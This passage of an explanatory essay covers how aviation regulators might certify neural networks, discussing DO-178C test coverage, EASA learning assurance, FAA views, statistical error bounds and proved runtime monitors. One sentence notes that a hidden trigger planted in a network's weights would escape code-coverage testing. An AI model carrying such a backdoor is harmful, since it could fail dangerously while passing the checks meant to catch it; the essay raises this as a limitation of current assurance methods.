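An experiment with written and trained networks could help settle whether the obstacle is size or obscurity. Researchers would build pairs of networks, one with written weights and one with trained weights, that have the same shape and play the same game equally well. Agents would get the same budget to prove the same property of each network, and Lean would check the proofs. Existing verifiers could probably handle a pair the size of the Breakout networks, so the informative pairs would be 100 or 10,000 times larger. If the proofs grew roughly in step with size for both kinds, neither size nor obscurity would put proof out of reach,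 and the remaining problem would be the resources needed for larger proofs. If the agents succeeded only with the written networks, obscurity would be the obstacle, and developers who wanted proofs would have to train for structure. If the agents failed with both, size alone would be enough to prevent proof.

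## What evidence regulators should accept

When a manufacturer wants to put a neural network in a cockpit, regulators have to decide what evidence is enough, even though researchers don't yet know which networks they can prove properties of. Aviation is the clearest case because its software rules are strict and assume that people wrote down the software's behaviour.

### DO-178C

Aircraft makers in the United States and Europe follow a software standard called DO-178C, which grades software by the worst effect a failure could have. The aircraft as a whole has targets for how rare such failures must be, but DO-178C requires more thorough work on software whose failure could do more harm, rather than a measured failure rate.

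| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual target | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | loss of the aircraft | one in a billion hours | every decision, with each condition shown to matter |
| B | death or serious injury of a few people | one in 10 million hours | every decision, both ways |
| C | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | one in 100,000 hours | every statement |
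| D | slightly more work for the crew | one in 1,000 hours | no rule about the code |

At levels A to C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace backwards, so every piece of code must have a requirement that explains why it is there.

The strictest measure in the table is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For every decision in the program, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough:

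| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, and tests 1 and 3 only in the second. If the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", test 1 would still pass, and so would a test with the aircraft in the air and the lever untouched. The decision is true in one of those tests and false in the other, which satisfies level B. Test 2 would fail, because the reversers would deploy in flight. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC may need only 11 tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

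Engineers write the tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If the tests never run some piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. A secret password check in the source code would show up this way.

### Networks under DO-178C

The code that runs a simple network is short. For each unit, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A single test goes through every loop, and in a network with hundreds of units, it will almost certainly produce both negative and positive sums. The only decision, whether the sum is negative, has one condition, so that one test probably achieves full MC/DC.

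*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, makes this point. Test coverage of the code would be complete even if every weight were random, and a hidden trigger in the weights would not show up as untested code.

Tracing each part of the design to a requirement also fails for neural networks. A requirement might say that the network must recognise a runway, but no engineer can say which part of that requirement the weight −0.1 in the third layer implements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this as a gap in the current approach to certification, because a machine produced the detailed design and people can't trace it directly to the system's purpose.

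The difficulty also arises in systems that aren't learned. The collision-avoidance table has billions of computed scores, and a few lines of code look them up. A handful of tests would cover those lines but check very little of the advice.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers of learned parts to provide "learning assurance". They must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model performs as required, and that it copes with new inputs and small disturbances. Much of the evidence is therefore about data rather than code.

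Developers first define the conditions in which the model must work, called its operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central to the approach. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways from up to 3 km away, with visibility above 5 km.

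The domain then determines what data the developers need. Suppose they divide distance, visibility, sun angle and runway width into five ranges each, which makes 625 combinations. At 100 test images per combination, they need 62,500. If the network makes no mistakes on the 100 images for one combination, the 3/n bound puts its error rate there at no more than about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 images per combination, or nearly 1.9 million. The images must also be independent, so a hundred frames from one approach don't count as a hundred tests.

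Ten such variables would make almost 10 million combinations, and nobody can be sure they have listed every variable that matters. EASA asks for measurable bounds on how well a model generalises to new data. The National Academies warn that statistical guarantees of this kind depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

Other requirements cover what happens after training. Developers must show that the model performs no worse on the aircraft's hardware than on the training computers, since rounding and the order of operations may differ, and must reassess it if the hardware changes. The system must also record data in service so that the manufacturer can watch for problems and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

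The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more weight on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the planned industry standard emphasises the development process over the deployed model. It wants figures for that model's expected error, the confidence in its output, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Network verifiers could help with the last figure. EASA is also looking at formal methods and runtime monitors as possible evidence.

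### The rules in late 2026

None of the main rules for learned systems in aviation is final. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, in response to the requirements in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation site. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

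EASA's concept paper of June 2026 is also only a proposed version, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logic, so EASA's guidance on AI will cover more than learned systems. Reinforcement learning raises a new problem for the evidence, because its training data doesn't include correct answers against which to count errors.

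The industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and an analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled data before they enter service and then stay fixed. It will not apply above level C.

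The clearest example of regulatory acceptance is an agreement about evidence, which is a step short of approving a product. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, a job that a slower conventional algorithm already did. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with the rules, and the FAA recorded this in an approved paper.

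The agreement also covers close to the easiest possible case. The older algorithm can supply correct answers to compare with the network's, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The function is at level D, where DO-178C requires neither code coverage nor tracing requirements down to individual pieces of code. The agreement shows that the FAA will consider a network, but reaching it didn't require solving the problems that make networks hard to certify at higher levels.

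More demanding functions were also nearing approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names a system that warns of runway overruns as the likely first candidate, followed by one that detects other aircraft. But in October 2025 the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

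### Evidence before release

The National Academies think the gap involves more than missing paperwork. The methods that keep faults out of ordinary software generally don't suit learned parts, because nobody builds those parts from a specification. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. The National Academies also find that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers use different methods, have different cultures and rarely work together.

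The National Academies consider it essentially impossible for statistical learning alone to get from a 5% error rate to the 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems need. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the first counts misread images and the second counts failures of a whole subsystem. If a camera system missed a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and each miss were independent, it would miss the same person ten times in a row only about once in 10 trillion. But the misses aren't independent, and the system may miss someone in dark clothes in all ten frames. The National Academies therefore seem right to conclude that engineers have to design the rest of the system to cope with unreliable perception.

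Regulators also differ in when they ask for evidence. The FAA usually gets involved early in development, while the American road-safety regulator tends to do so near the end. The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. They suggest review boards like those that approve experiments on people.

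For driverless cars, road testing alone can't meet this demand. The words "broad use" still allow a gradual release, in which a company starts with a few cars and adds more only if the record so far justifies it. The FAA plans a similar approach for aviation, starting with low-risk functions and with settings such as cargo flights and experimental aircraft.

### Hardware that keeps learning

All these plans depend on the model in service being the one the regulator approved. The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will start with the learned ones. A brain-like chip with fixed weights could in principle be approved the same way as any other network, but there is currently no way to approve one that keeps learning.

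Kashif and colleagues find the same assumption in AI regulation generally. If a chip learns in use, its weights may be impossible to export for an audit and will change afterwards. Its training records are never complete because it keeps training. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their training data, which is hard to do for a device that learns from whatever it encounters.

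Their argument about computing power is weaker. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kashif and colleagues argue that brain-like chips escape such limits, citing IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a language model with about 73 times the energy efficiency of a leading graphics processor. But that figure is for running a finished model, and the threshold counts only the operations used to train it.

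Kashif and colleagues recommend classifying hardware by whether its weights are fixed, and building audit logs into the chips. A regulator could also approve a range of weights covered by a proof, instead of a single network, provided the hardware keeps its weights within that range.

### Equal or different standards

Some engineers think a learned part should meet the same standard as an explicitly programmed one. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who described Collins's work on the cruising-altitude network, says engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". A pilot doesn't care whether a neural network or conventional software does the job. A more lenient standard for networks would reward manufacturers for replacing checkable code with something nobody can check, while a stricter one might keep out a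 network that spots other aircraft better than pilots do.

The argument for different standards is that the same test can provide less evidence about a network than about a conventional program. Suppose a program sounds a warning below 500 feet. If it passes a test at 300 feet, anyone who reads the code can see that it treats 412 feet the same way. A network that passes at 300 feet could still stay silent at 412. Coverage measures such as MC/DC are informative because a program usually handles all the inputs on one path in the same way, which can't be assumed of a network without further analysis.

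Regulators can accept both arguments by keeping the safety target the same and letting the evidence depend on the system's form. Code written by an AI agent would then go through DO-178C like any other code. The standard's DO-333 supplement already lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs, and the same principle could apply to a small network whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. For the cruising-altitude network, a verifier might prove that the recommendation stays within safe limits for every permitted input.

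Keeping the target the same also means not asking more of networks than of written programs. Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours for level A software. Regulators accept such software because of how people built and checked it, so they should not demand that measurement from a network.

Nobody can write down the full property to prove for a network that interprets camera images, so most of the evidence has to be statistical. By the 3/n bound, showing that the network meets the level C target takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 1,000 devices could accumulate in under two weeks. The same devices would need more than three years to show that it meets the level B target. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their limit at level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, but level C is also roughly the highest level at which measurement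 is practical.

A manufacturer who wants to use a network at a higher level of criticality will probably need a proved monitor that stops the network's mistakes from becoming catastrophic. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses such monitors and calls for more research on them and for new AI-specific standards. EASA won't treat a network as less critical just because it is part of a larger system, so the manufacturer would have to show that the monitor catches the dangerous mistakes in time.
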